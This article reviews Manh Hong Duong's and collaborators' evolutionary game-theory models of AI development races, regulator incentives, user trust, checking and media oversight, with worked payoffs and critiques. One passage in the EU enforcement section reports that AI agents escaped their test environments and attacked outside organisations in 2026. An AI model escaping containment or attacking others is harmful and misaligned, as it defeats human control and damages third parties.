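# Manh Hong Duong and evolutionary game models of AI races and regulation

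## Duong's work and the AI race models that came before it

Manh Hong Duong is Professor of Mathematics at the University of Birmingham. He works mainly on differential equations and systems of many interacting particles. Since about 2016 he has also published on evolutionary game theory, the study of how behaviours spread in a population when people copy those who do better. This work led him to artificial intelligence (AI). With The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and other co-authors, he has modelled how AI developers, users, regulators and the media influence one another.

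Duong earned his first degree in Hanoi, a master's at Eindhoven and Kaiserslautern, and a joint doctorate from Eindhoven and Bath in 2014. After posts at Warwick and Imperial College London, he moved to Birmingham in 2018 and became a professor in 2024, according to his University of Birmingham staff page, *Professor Hong Duong*. He leads a project funded by the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which runs from May 2024 to June 2027, according to the university's *Evolutionary Game Theory Under Uncertainty* page. His list of events for 2026 includes a Birmingham workshop in May, the university's Institute for Data and AI's *Game Theory in the Era of AI*, and his inaugural lecture in November. He seems to have made no policy statements himself, so the only guide to his views on AI is his joint papers, most of which have ten or more authors.

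Duong's long collaboration with Han began with the purely mathematical question of how many equilibria a game has when nobody knows the payoffs exactly. An equilibrium here is a mix of behaviours in which none is gaining on the others. Finding one means solving a polynomial equation, and no general formula exists for equations of degree five or more, so earlier studies had been limited to games of two or three players. Duong, Han and Hoang Minh Tran treated the payoffs as random numbers and worked out how many equilibria to expect, and with what probabilities, for any number of players. Duong explains the idea plainly in the University of Birmingham's *Mathematician pairs two seemingly unrelated theories to boost understanding*, and Duong and Han (2024) survey the field in *Evolutionary dynamics with random payoff matrices*.

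### The method in a small example

The AI papers use a different part of the same toolkit, which a game with five people can illustrate. Duong and Han (2021) study the Donation game in *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives in finite populations*. Suppose a cooperator gives up 1 so that the other person receives 2, while a defector gives up nothing and still receives whatever the other person gives. Two cooperators then earn 1 each, and two defectors earn 0. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gains 2. Everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect, but each person does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

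If two of the five cooperate, a cooperator earns −0.5 on average over the four people they might meet, and a defector earns 1. The gap of 1.5 is the same for every mix of cooperators and defectors in this game. From time to time, one person looks at another and copies them with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more the other person earns. This is the Fermi rule, and β, the intensity of selection, sets how strongly payoff differences affect copying. At β = 0, the probability of copying is always 0.5. At β = 1, a defector who looks at a cooperator copies with probability 0.18, and a cooperator who looks at a defector copies with probability 0.82.

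In a very large population, chance effects average out and the replicator equation describes how behaviours spread. A behaviour's share of the population changes at a rate equal to that share multiplied by the difference between the behaviour's payoff and the population average. With 40% cooperators, a cooperator earns −0.2 and the population average is 0.4, so the cooperators' share changes at a rate of 0.4 × (−0.2 − 0.4) = −0.24 per unit of time, and it keeps falling until no cooperators remain.

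Small populations behave less predictably. With copying alone, everyone eventually does the same thing and no further change is possible. Modellers therefore add mutation, meaning that a person occasionally tries the other behaviour at random. If mutation is rare enough, the new behaviour either spreads to the whole population or disappears before the next mutation. The population then switches between everyone cooperating and everyone defecting. The probabilities of takeover in each direction determine the share of time it spends in each state, which is called the stationary distribution. For the five people above, it is as follows.

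| Intensity of selection (β) | Chance that one cooperator takes over | Chance that one defector takes over | Share of time spent cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 35% |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.78 | 0.2% |

Although the payoffs are identical in every row, the long-run result ranges from half the time to almost never, depending on a number that Duong and Han describe as specific to each population. Anyone modelling AI companies has to assume a value for that number.

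### The short race and its three zones

The best-known use of this method on AI is a race model that Duong did not work on. In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco C. Santos and Tom Lenaerts asked when competition to be first with a powerful AI system pushes developers to skip safety work, and when a regulator should step in. They used theory because data on such a race are hard to get. The journal version, published in 2020, has the more cautious subtitle "A Social Dynamics Analysis of an Idealised AI Race".

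Two developers race over W rounds of work. In each round they split a market worth b in proportion to their speed, and whoever finishes first wins a prize B, which they share if they tie. A safe developer pays a safety cost c every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at speed s > 1, but with probability p suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned. An unsafe developer may also be found out in any round, in which case it earns nothing from that round's market.

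The usual parameter values are W = 100, B = 10,000, b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. If nobody is ever found out, the average payoffs per round are these.

| | Against a safe developer | Against an unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer earns | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe developer earns | 152.4 × (1 − p) | 77 × (1 − p) |

The prize is worth far more than the market. Spread over the race, it comes to 100 a round, compared with 4 from the market. For an unsafe developer the prize is worth 150 a round, because it needs only two thirds as many rounds to finish.

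The developers as a group would earn more by all being safe if the disaster probability p is above about 0.34, the point at which 77 × (1 − p) falls below 51. When the prize is large enough for the market to be ignored, the threshold becomes p = 1 − 1/s, or 0.33 at this speed.

Whether copying leads developers to safety depends on a separate condition, risk dominance. A single safe newcomer must be more likely to take over an unsafe population than a single unsafe newcomer is to take over a safe one. In a large population, this holds if the safe row of the table adds up to more than the unsafe row. Here, 51.6 must exceed 229.4 × (1 − p), so p must be above about 0.78. The general boundary is p = 1 − 1/(3s). The 3 arises because an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against another unsafe one, whereas a safe developer wins half against a safe rival and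 nothing against an unsafe one.

The two boundaries mark off three zones:

- **Compliance zone (p above 0.78).** Disaster is so likely that developers copy the safe ones without being told to. A regulator has nothing to add.
- **Dilemma zone (p between 0.33 and 0.78).** The group would earn more if everyone were safe, but copying leads to everyone being unsafe.
- **Innovation zone (p below 0.33).** Unsafe development spreads, and it also earns the group more. Enforcing safety lowers the total.

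At p = 0.6, in the dilemma zone, each developer earns 51 if all are safe and about 31 if all are unsafe. A single unsafe developer among safe ones earns 61, so others copy it until all are unsafe and everyone earns less than before. Han and colleagues see a case for regulating a short race only in this zone.

More competitors make the problem worse. With five developers in each race, the lower boundary stays at 0.33 but the upper one rises to 0.94, because a larger field is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, who then wins. Retaliation does not help either. The model also includes conditional developers, who start out safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. This kind of tit-for-tat sustains cooperation well in long repeated games, but in a short race it comes too late because the unsafe developer gets ahead in the first round and stays there.

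The innovation zone's name can mislead, because "social welfare" in this model is the average payoff of the developers. The advice to leave low-risk races alone therefore reflects only what is good for developers. At p = 0.3, developers earn about 54 each if all are unsafe and 51 if all are safe, so safety rules count as harmful even though the chance of disaster is 30%. In a supplement, a disaster also wipes out the rival's payoff, and the boundaries of the short race do not move. But no version includes payoffs for users and bystanders. If it included their losses from a disaster, the lower boundary would fall and the dilemma zone would grow, by an amount that depends entirely on the size of those losses.

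### Why a long race can call for more risk

When the end of the race is very far away, the prize hardly matters, and developers earn mainly from the market in each round. Speed then no longer affects the comparison between an all-safe and an all-unsafe population, and monitoring becomes important.

Suppose each unsafe developer has a 50% chance per round of being found out, with the market and safety cost as before. Two safe developers earn 1 each per round. Two unsafe ones earn 1.5 × (1 − p) each, which is more than 1 when the risk p is below a third. Yet copying favours safety at every level of risk, because an unsafe developer who is found out loses that round's whole market to its rival. A safe developer facing an unsafe one earns 1.8, while the unsafe one earns at most 1.2. So when p is below a third, developers settle on safety although they would all earn more if all were unsafe. This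 reverses the dilemma of the short race, and Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should encourage risk-taking here, for instance by monitoring less.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on what the model leaves out. The only benefit of safety work in the model is preventing the developer's own disaster. Customers pay as much for an unsafe product as for a safe one, so safety work just lowers the developer's payoff when disasters are unlikely.

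Without monitoring, conditional developers beat unsafe ones once p passes 0.25, but the group does better with safety only above 0.5, so developers again appear too cautious between these values. This gap arises because the payoff formula leaves out conditional developers' disaster risk while they retaliate, even though they are skipping safety themselves by then. Including that risk raises their threshold to 0.5 and closes the gap. The case for promoting risk in long races is therefore considerably weaker than the case for regulating the middle zone of short ones.

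### Sanctions, rewards and voluntary commitments

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, the same four authors, including Han and Pereira, then asked what could be done about the dilemma zone. In their model, safe developers can give up some of their own speed to change a rival's. Punishers slow down a rival that was unsafe in the previous round, and rewarders speed up one that was safe.

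Punishers win throughout the dilemma zone even if punishing slows them as much as it slows the unsafe rival, provided the slowdown is enough to stop the rival. In that case, neither developer ever finishes the race. Rewards help only if they speed up the recipient more than they slow the rewarder. They also suffer from free-riding, since a safe developer who accepts rewards but never gives any always does better than one who gives them. In one comparison at p = 0.75, where giving up one unit of speed changed the other developer's speed by one unit, unsafe developers made up 34% of the long-run population when punishers were available and 90% when rewarders were.

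At low risk, punishment that is effective and takes little from the punisher also suppresses unsafe development in the innovation zone, which the paper calls over-regulation. Rewards left that zone unchanged. The paper suggests rewards where the risk of a technology is still unknown, and sanctions where it is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products. Anyone who thinks the innovation zone is too large, for the reasons above, will worry less about over-regulation and favour sanctions more.

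In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues look for a scheme that works without anyone knowing the risk in advance. Before a race, two developers can sign an agreement to be safe. If both sign and one cheats, the other developer or an outside institution slows the cheater down. Nobody punishes a developer for being unsafe if it refused to sign.

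Developers who refuse to sign don't take over because those who sign and punish are safe only with a partner who has also signed. Against a refuser they skip safety too, so refusing brings no lead. In the simulations, refusers dominated when risk was low, signers who punish dominated in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and developers who are safe without signing dominated at higher risk. In each range, the dominant strategy was also the one that earned the group most. Enforcement is the weak point, because when punishment slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers signed, cheated and survived. The scheme also relies on a threat to abandon safety whenever a rival won't commit, which is harmless in a model without bystanders but much less attractive in the real world.

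### A race between firms that look ahead

Developers in all these models copy whoever is doing well, without considering what a rival will do next. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume instead that firms anticipate their rivals' moves. The paper followed a public call in September 2026 by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, to slow frontier development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them.

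Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from a full pause to a maximum of 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, slower than the maximum. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits, and this risk does not shrink as the gap widens. A firm's profit grows with its own capability and falls, less steeply, as its rival's capability grows. "Racing" means always going at full speed. "Pacing" means, roughly, keeping level with safety knowledge and pausing when ahead of it.

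The outcome depends on two cutoffs for the level of risk. In one of the paper's examples, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate 2, its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate 1, and g is one half.

- The lower cutoff is (1 − g) × (2 − 1) = 0.5. Below it permanent pacing cannot last, because either firm can earn more by racing alone, whatever the other does.
- The upper cutoff is (1 − g) × 2 = 1. Above it racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.
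- Between the two, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Two firms that start level with safety both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone.

In the middle range, the payoffs from racing and slowing down can be close. At a risk level of 0.9, a leader facing a rival that always races gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races.

The middle range is where the two kinds of model disagree. In the short race of Han and colleagues, developers copy one another and end up at the unsafe outcome, which they leave only if someone intervenes. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh, firms can hold each other to a safe pace by threatening to race if the other does. The threat works because their race has no finish line that one firm could cross first, and because a disaster ruins both firms.

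Pacing also requires each firm to see what the other is doing. If new capabilities stay hidden until deployment, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts, and in much of the middle range pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Above the upper cutoff, it survives any delay. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who work inside the companies and report on internal progress, which is a lighter intervention than fines. The firms in their model, too, care only about profit, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took losses to society into account.

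### How Duong comes into it

Duong is connected to the 2020 race paper and the two papers on incentives and commitments through Han and a shared method, but he is not an author of any of them. The 2021 paper by Duong and Han uses the same copying rule and the same assumption of rare mutation. Its acknowledgements credit Han with a grant, RFP2-154, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. The same grant supported Han, Pereira and Lenaerts on the race paper. The 2021 paper is about cooperation in general and does not model an AI race. It studies how an institution can get the behaviour it wants at the lowest cost, a problem that Han and colleagues left for future work in their study of commitments.

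Duong's earliest paper on AI governance appears to be from March 2024, more than four years after the first version of the race model. The paper adds users, whom the race model leaves out, and lets them choose whether to adopt an AI system.

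## When regulators enforce safety and users trust AI

In this model, safety depends on three groups: users who may adopt an AI system, developers who may comply with safety rules, and regulators who may enforce them. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, treat regulators as players with their own interests because governments may leave enforcement to for-profit auditors. The eleven authors, including Duong, appear in alphabetical order, so the order doesn't indicate who did what. They wrote the paper at a workshop funded by the Future of Life Institute. The journal *Applied Mathematics and Computation* published it online in July 2025 and in its January 2026 issue.

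### Choices and payoffs

Each encounter involves one user, one developer and one regulator. A user who adopts a safe system gains b_U. An unsafe system gives the user ε times that benefit, where ε is the risk factor, and does net harm when ε is below zero. The developer earns b_P from a sale, pays a safety cost c_P if it complies, and is fined u if an enforcing regulator catches it not complying. The regulator receives funding b_R whenever a user adopts. Enforcing costs it c_R, and punishing a developer costs a further v.

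| | If the user adopts | If the user does not |
|---|---|---|
| User | b_U from a safe system, ε × b_U from an unsafe one | 0 |
| Developer who complies | b_P − c_P | −c_P |
| Developer who does not | b_P, or b_P − u under an enforcing regulator | 0 |
| Regulator that enforces | b_R − c_R, less v if the developer is unsafe | −c_R |
| Regulator that does not | b_R | 0 |

Members of each group copy others in the same group who earn more. Let x be the share of users who trust and adopt, y the share of developers who comply, and z the share of regulators who enforce. Three payoff differences then decide which way each group moves:

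- Adopting gains a user b_U × (y + ε(1 − y)).
- Complying gains a developer u × x × z − c_P.
- Enforcing gains a regulator −c_R − v × x × (1 − y).

Whatever the mix of behaviours, a regulator gets a lower payoff by enforcing safety than by not enforcing it. Users cannot see whether a regulator is enforcing the rules, so it receives funding either way, and enforcement only adds costs. The fine u does not appear in the difference between the two payoffs, so raising it would not give regulators a reason to enforce.

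Once enforcement has died out, a developer who complies loses c_P, so compliance dies out too. All users then adopt unsafe systems if ε is above zero, because a poor system is still better than none, and adopt nothing if ε is below zero. With b_U = 4 and ε = 0.2, each user gets 0.8 from an unsafe system, where a safe one would have given 4.

### Paying regulators to catch unsafe developers

One remedy is for the government to reward a regulator each time it catches an unsafe developer whose system a user has adopted. The net reward is this reward minus v, the cost of punishing. A regulator's gain from enforcing is then x × (1 − y) × net reward − c_R, which can be positive.

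However, regulators earn the reward only when they catch developers who don't comply. When all developers comply, an enforcing regulator earns no reward and still incurs c_R, so regulators begin to stop enforcing. Full compliance with full enforcement therefore cannot last, however large the reward.

Alalawi and colleagues ran this version with c_P = 0.5, u = 1.5, c_R = 0.5 and a net reward of 1.5. Suppose all users trust AI, as eventually happens when ε is above zero. Developers then gain by complying when more than a third of regulators enforce (1.5 × 1/3 = 0.5), and regulators gain by enforcing when more than a third of developers are unsafe. If half of developers comply and 10% of regulators enforce, regulators gain 0.25 by enforcing, so enforcement spreads while compliance is still falling. Compliance recovers once enforcement passes one third. Once compliance passes two thirds, there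 are so few offenders that regulators lose by enforcing, and enforcement declines until unsafe work returns and the cycle repeats.

The cycle goes around the point where two thirds of developers comply and one third of regulators enforce, which are also the average shares over a full cycle. The equations give a separate closed loop for each starting point, so a population that starts with large swings keeps having them. The preprint calls the cycle a stable limit cycle, but a stable limit cycle would draw in nearby paths.

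Once the fine exceeds the safety cost, raising it further does not increase average compliance. Average enforcement is c_P/u, and average compliance is 1 − c_R/(net reward). Doubling the fine to 3 halves enforcement to one sixth and leaves compliance at two thirds, because regulators enforce just enough less to cancel the larger fine. Doubling the net reward to 3 raises compliance to five sixths. If the fine is smaller than the safety cost, the cycle ends and the outcome is worse, because developers stay unsafe and pay the fine while regulators keep collecting rewards for catching them.

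When ε is negative, the state in which users don't adopt AI, developers don't comply and regulators don't enforce is always stable, because regulators cannot earn a reward when nobody uses AI. The cycle can still survive in a very large population that starts with a lot of trust if unsafe systems are only moderately harmful. At the values above, a trusting user earns an average of (2/3 + ε/3) × b_U over one cycle, which is positive for any ε above −2. Alalawi and colleagues found no trust when ε was negative in simulations of finite populations with rare mutation. In these simulations, each group behaves uniformly almost all the time, so eventually every developer is unsafe at once and users stop using AI.

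For ε below zero, the preprint wrongly lists trust and compliance without enforcement as a stable state if the fine exceeds the safety cost. By the paper's own formula, a small group of unsafe developers would grow there at rate c_P, because they save the safety cost and nobody fines them. The state is therefore unstable, although a simulation can stay near it while unsafe developers are still rare.

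The other mistake concerns the mix at which all three groups are in balance. The correct shares are:

- x = c_R(1 − ε)/(net reward)
- y = −ε/(1 − ε)
- z = c_P × (net reward)/(u × c_R × (1 − ε))

The preprint omits c_R from the last formula and requires the reward to be smaller than the cost of punishing, when it must be larger. With the corrected formula, at ε = −0.5 and the values above, half of users trust, one third of developers comply and two thirds of regulators enforce. The preprint's formula would give an enforcement rate of one third, at which the expected fine is only half the safety cost. The corrected equilibrium is unstable, so the population does not settle there.

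### Trusting only regulators that enforce

In the second remedy, which Alalawi and colleagues call conditional trust, each regulator has a public reputation and users adopt a system only if its regulator enforces. A regulator that stops enforcing therefore loses its users, and with them its funding. By enforcing, it gains x × b_R − c_R + x × (1 − y) × net reward, and the first term, x × b_R, remains when developers comply.

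Suppose all users trust AI conditionally, all developers comply with safety rules and all regulators enforce them. A user who gives up AI loses b_U. A developer who skips safety saves c_P but loses u, and a regulator who stops enforcing saves c_R but loses b_R. The state is stable when u exceeds c_P and b_R exceeds c_R. These conditions don't depend on ε or the reward for catching offenders, so the result holds even for very harmful systems and without a bonus from the government.

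The simulations used 100 users, 100 developers and 100 regulators, with an intensity of selection of 0.1. All three benefits were 4, the safety cost was 0.5, the fine was 1.5 and the punishment cost was 0.5. Alalawi and colleagues varied the reward and compared a low-cost regulator with a high-cost one.

| | Users cannot see enforcement | Users trust only enforcing regulators |
|---|---|---|
| c_R = 0.5, ε above 0 | Everyone adopts. Systems are unsafe at low rewards, and the cycle appears at higher ones | Adoption, compliance and enforcement at every reward |
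| c_R = 0.5, ε below 0 | No adoption | Adoption, compliance and enforcement at every reward |
| c_R = 5, ε above 0 | Users adopt mostly unsafe systems | Adoption falls, and some compliance appears in a cycle if the reward is high |
| c_R = 5, ε below 0 | No adoption | No adoption |

The condition on the regulator's income explains the difference between the upper and lower rows. When enforcement costs 0.5, a regulator that stops enforcing gives up 4 in income to save 0.5. When enforcement costs 5, it gives up 4 to save 5, so the safe state does not last. Conditional trust then leaves users of mildly risky AI worse off, because they refuse systems that would have done them some good.

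With the same numbers, a population with no enforcement can become safe. Without enforcement, conditional users adopt nothing and earn the same as non-adopters, so their share drifts at random. At the lower cost, once more than one in seven users are conditional, a regulator gains by enforcing even if there is no reward and every developer is unsafe. At the higher cost, enforcement never starts unless the reward exceeds 1.5, even if every user is conditional.

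This is the paper's most useful result, but it depends on users getting accurate information about regulators at no cost, and on which users the model includes. The conditional version includes users who trust conditionally and users who stay away, but none who trust unconditionally. In the safe state, unconditional users would earn the same as conditional ones and could spread by chance. Regulators would keep enforcing only while more than c_R/b_R of users, or one in eight at the lower cost, still trusted conditionally. Any cost of checking would reduce that share further. The result may also not carry over to other kinds of decision-maker. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* suggests that conditional trust may make outcomes worse when language models play the three roles.

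Another weak point is the assumption, in the condition b_R > c_R, that a regulator earns more when more people adopt AI under its supervision. This might describe an auditor funded by fees. A public authority with a fixed budget loses no income when fewer people adopt AI, so it is closer to the first version of the model, where enforcement dies out.

### Policy advice and the missing race

Alalawi and colleagues recommend that governments build their own capacity to assess large AI systems, as the UK did with its AI Safety Institute, and subsidise organisations that make regulation more effective. They worry that c_R will be high for frontier AI because evaluators need the same expensive hardware and experts as developers. The advice fits the model if the money lowers the cost of enforcement, or if a regulator loses it by failing to enforce. A grant that regulators receive whether or not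 they enforce would have no effect in the model, because it adds the same amount to both payoffs.

The paper also recommends that governments help users tell effective regulators from ineffective ones. A public register of models would let users see which evaluations each system has undergone, and regulators could announce their planned tests in advance. Both ideas follow naturally from conditional trust. The paper's suggestions on monitoring large training runs, computing hardware and international institutions are much less connected to the model, which includes none of these.

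The authors acknowledge that each participant has very few choices. Users cannot choose between rival AI systems, so a safe developer sells no more than an unsafe one under the same regulator. Letting users choose might strengthen the case for safety, provided they could tell the systems apart. Companies also cannot move to a jurisdiction with looser rules. If they could, raising a fine above the cost of moving would not deter them any further.

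*Trust AI Regulation?* leaves out the race between developers, and this matters most for its condition u > c_P, which requires the fine to exceed the cost of safety. In its model, a developer who skips safety saves only that cost. In the middle of the dilemma zone of Han and colleagues' short race, a lone unsafe developer gains about 10 a round by skipping safety work that costs 1. A fine of 1.5 would satisfy the condition but make almost no difference in that race.

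Fines may not be the best tool for a race. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy describes a working paper on competition to build artificial general intelligence, in which limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them can be the better policy because it gives them room to work on safety as well as capability. According to the paper, a publicly supported project that puts safety ahead of speed also has merit.

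### When a weak rule is worse than none

Even a rule that everyone obeys can reduce safety if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025; since published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) studies a general-purpose developer, which builds a model first, and a specialist, which adapts it for a use such as medicine. The two companies share the revenue, and each pays for its own safety work. Like Fudenberg and Koh's firms, they look ahead.

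In the simplest version, from the first draft by Laufer and colleagues, safety is the product's only feature. Revenue equals the final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The three cases below assume that revenue is split equally.

| Minimum safety level | Added by the developer | Added by the specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
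|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49, for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the second case, the developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 to sell anything, so it does no safety work and leaves the specialist to pay for all of it. The specialist accepts this because it still makes a tiny profit. The product ends up slightly less safe than without a rule.

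Both firms end up richer in the third case. Each wants the other to do more safety work, but neither can trust the other's promise to do so, because the specialist moves last and would cut back. A binding rule on both firms makes the promises credible.

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer defines a "weak" minimum as one at or below the safety level the firms would have reached anyway. In the example, the harm occurs only for minimums between 0.375 and 0.5, and safety falls by at most a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer prefers to carry on as before. Laufer and colleagues prove that some harmful minimum exists whenever costs are quadratic and the market already rewards both safety and performance, within stated limits on how far one raises the cost of the other. They do not show that such minimums are common in law, and Laufer says the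 model does not measure any existing law. How competition among several specialists would change the result is still an open question.

The model also lets a specialist fully make up for safety work that the developer skipped. In practice, as Laufer points out, a company that adapts an AI model cannot easily find the weaknesses it inherits. The loss of safety could therefore be larger than in the example. This seems a good reason to regulate the general-purpose developer directly, and regulating that firm alone never backfires in the model.

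Laufer and colleagues assume that firms either obey the rule or face a strict penalty, while Alalawi and colleagues ask whether anyone will impose that penalty. A government needs both a strict penalty and someone willing to impose it, and the European Union is an early test of whether a government can have both.

### The EU's power to fine

The EU's AI Act places duties on both developers of general-purpose AI and companies that build applications. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the general-purpose developers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*. These fines are a real-world counterpart of u, though the law sets a maximum and the model assumes a fixed amount.

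The 3% limit exceeds €15 million once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €50 million could in principle be fined 30% of it, while one with €10 billion could be fined at most 3%, or €300 million. If the large company's chance of being fined were one in three, the same as the share of regulators that enforce at the centre of the cycle, its expected fine would be at most 1% of turnover. It would still profit on average if it gained more than this by releasing a model early.

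The first cases may come soon. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and attacked outside organisations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. By mid-October the Commission's AI Office was investigating both companies, although lawyers disputed whether the Act covers such incidents (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal proceedings could open that month (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

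The model fits this case only loosely, because its regulators copy their highest-earning peers, whereas a single office handles these cases for the whole EU. But the dispute over the Act's reach directly concerns z, the likelihood of enforcement. If the lawyers are right, the fine for this kind of incident is zero, whatever percentage the law sets. If the Commission opens proceedings, users will have some public evidence that the regulator enforces its rules, which is the information conditional trust requires.

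## How users learn whether an AI system is safe

Conditional trust works in the model of Alalawi and colleagues because users know, without having to investigate, which regulators enforce the rules. Real users have to find out, and can do so by checking AI systems themselves or relying on journalists and other commentators. Duong and his co-authors have modelled both methods, and have also had language models play the roles.

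### Users who check for themselves

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, define trust as checking less often. This separates trust from adoption, since a person can use an AI system every day and still verify every answer. In their model, one user deals with one developer for ten rounds. Each check lowers the user's payoff by m, the monitoring cost, and shows for certain whether the developer was safe. The model represents regulators only as a fixed fine on unsafe developers.

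There are five kinds of user:

- Always-adopters use the system every round and never check.
- Never-adopters stay away.
- Constant checkers adopt in the first round, check every round, and continue only if the developer was safe last time.
- Trusters start as constant checkers. After three safe rounds in a row they keep adopting and check only a quarter of the time.
- Distrusters also start as constant checkers. After three unsafe rounds in a row they stay away and check only a quarter of the time.

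In the main runs, a sale is worth 4 to the developer and a safe system is worth 4 to the user. The safety cost is 0.5, the fine is 0.1 and the risk factor ε is −0.2, so an unsafe system does some harm. The average payoffs per round are as follows.

| Kind of user | User earns from a safe developer | User earns from an unsafe developer | Safe developer earns | Unsafe developer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
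| Always-adopter | 4 | −0.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Never-adopter | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Constant checker | 4 − m | −0.08 − m | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Truster | 4 − 0.475m | −0.08 − m | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Distruster | 4 − m | −0.08 − 0.475m | 3.5 | 0.39 |

An unsafe developer sells to a checking user once and then loses the customer, so it averages (4 − 0.1)/10 = 0.39 a round, while a safe one earns 3.5. Removing the fine would only raise the unsafe developer's average to 0.4, and a safe developer would still earn more even if the relationship lasted just two rounds. If all users either always adopt or use some kind of checking strategy, developers earn more by being safe once about 11% of users check.

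Whether that many users will check depends on the monitoring cost. Bashir and colleagues ran the replicator equations from an equal mix of strategies. When the monitoring cost was low, developers became safe and distrusters became the most common type of user. At a cost of 0.5, an eighth of what a safe system is worth, safe development and user checking rose and fell in turn. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers became unsafe, and users then abandoned the technology.

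Users who always adopt get the highest payoff when nearly all developers are safe, because they avoid the cost of checking, while users who never adopt do best when nearly all developers are unsafe. Some form of checking is best only between these extremes, and that range shrinks quickly as the cost rises.

| Monitoring cost | Share of safe developers at which checking is the user's best choice |
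|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% to 93% |
| 0.5 | 8% to 49% |
| 1 | 16% to 20% |

In their abstract, Bashir and colleagues say that safe, widely adopted AI arises when penalties exceed the extra cost of safety and users can afford occasional checks. Yet the fine in these runs is only a fifth of the safety cost, and developers still became safe when checks were cheap. A fine above the safety cost keeps developers safe even after every user has stopped checking. With a smaller fine, safety depends on users who check, and users who always adopt slowly displace them whenever checking costs anything. According to the paper's stability analysis, no fully safe state is permanent in that case, so the low-cost run may show a long safe period that would eventually end. Policymakers can still conclude that cheap checks can largely make up for a fine that is too small.

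Bashir and colleagues also simulated 100 users and 100 developers with rare mutation. Adding trusters and distrusters to the other three strategies raised adoption at every monitoring cost. Part of this rise may come simply from the number of strategies, because refusing AI is one of three strategies without the additions and one of five with them.

### Learning from experience instead of copying

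People also learn from their own results, so Bashir and colleagues repeated the exercise with reinforcement learning. Each of 100 users and 100 developers kept a running estimate of what each strategy earned. They normally chose the one with the highest estimate, but 1% of the time they chose at random. The fine was again 0.1.

Safety persisted at higher monitoring costs than under copying. At a cost of 1, always-adopters became more common, but enough trusters remained to deter developers from building unsafe systems. At 1.5, more developers became unsafe. At 2, which is half the value of a safe system, both safety and adoption collapsed.

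The result depends on how people learn. When users and developers experimented 10% of the time, 56% of developers were still safe at a monitoring cost of 2. When they reacted faster to recent results, safe development collapsed at a cost of 1.5, and when they also experimented very little, it collapsed at 1. Experimentation helps partly because of how the model is set up. Three of the five strategies involve checking, so picking at random 10% of the time keeps 6% of users checking, which is more than half the share needed for developers to act safely.

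The assumption that a check always reveals the truth is harder to defend. Users can verify a citation or test code, but they cannot easily find a hidden security flaw or a risk to other people. For such problems m is very high, and the model predicts collapse unless the fine exceeds the safety cost. Bashir and colleagues recommend accessible audits, standard documentation and independent evaluations. These would lower m because many users could share the result of one check.

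### What commentators gain by investigating

Journalists can share checks in the same way, provided that they have a reason to investigate. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add commentators to the model of users, developers and regulators. A commentator who investigates pays c_I and always gives correct advice. One who doesn't investigate pays nothing but is wrong with probability p_w. Correct advice earns the commentator a reputational benefit b_I, and wrong advice costs it c_w. (One passage defines p_w as the chance of being right, but the payoff tables use the chance of being wrong.)

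If all users follow the advice, investigating is worthwhile when p_w × (b_I + c_w) is greater than c_I. Suppose guesses are wrong half the time (p_w = 0.5) and a mistake costs 1 (c_w = 1). An investigation that costs 0.5 is then worthwhile for any positive b_I, while one that costs 5 requires b_I to be above 9, more than twice what the user gains from a safe system. The share of users who follow the advice also matters, because commentators gain no reputation from users who ignore them. At c_I = 0.5 and b_I = 1, more than half of users must follow the advice before investigating is worthwhile.

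Balabanova and colleagues compare commentators who investigate developers with those who investigate regulators. The payoff tables give the conditions under which a safe outcome lasts.

| | Investigating developers | Investigating regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Users adopt a system if | its developer is safe | its regulator enforces the rules |
| Commentators | must gain by investigating | must gain by investigating |
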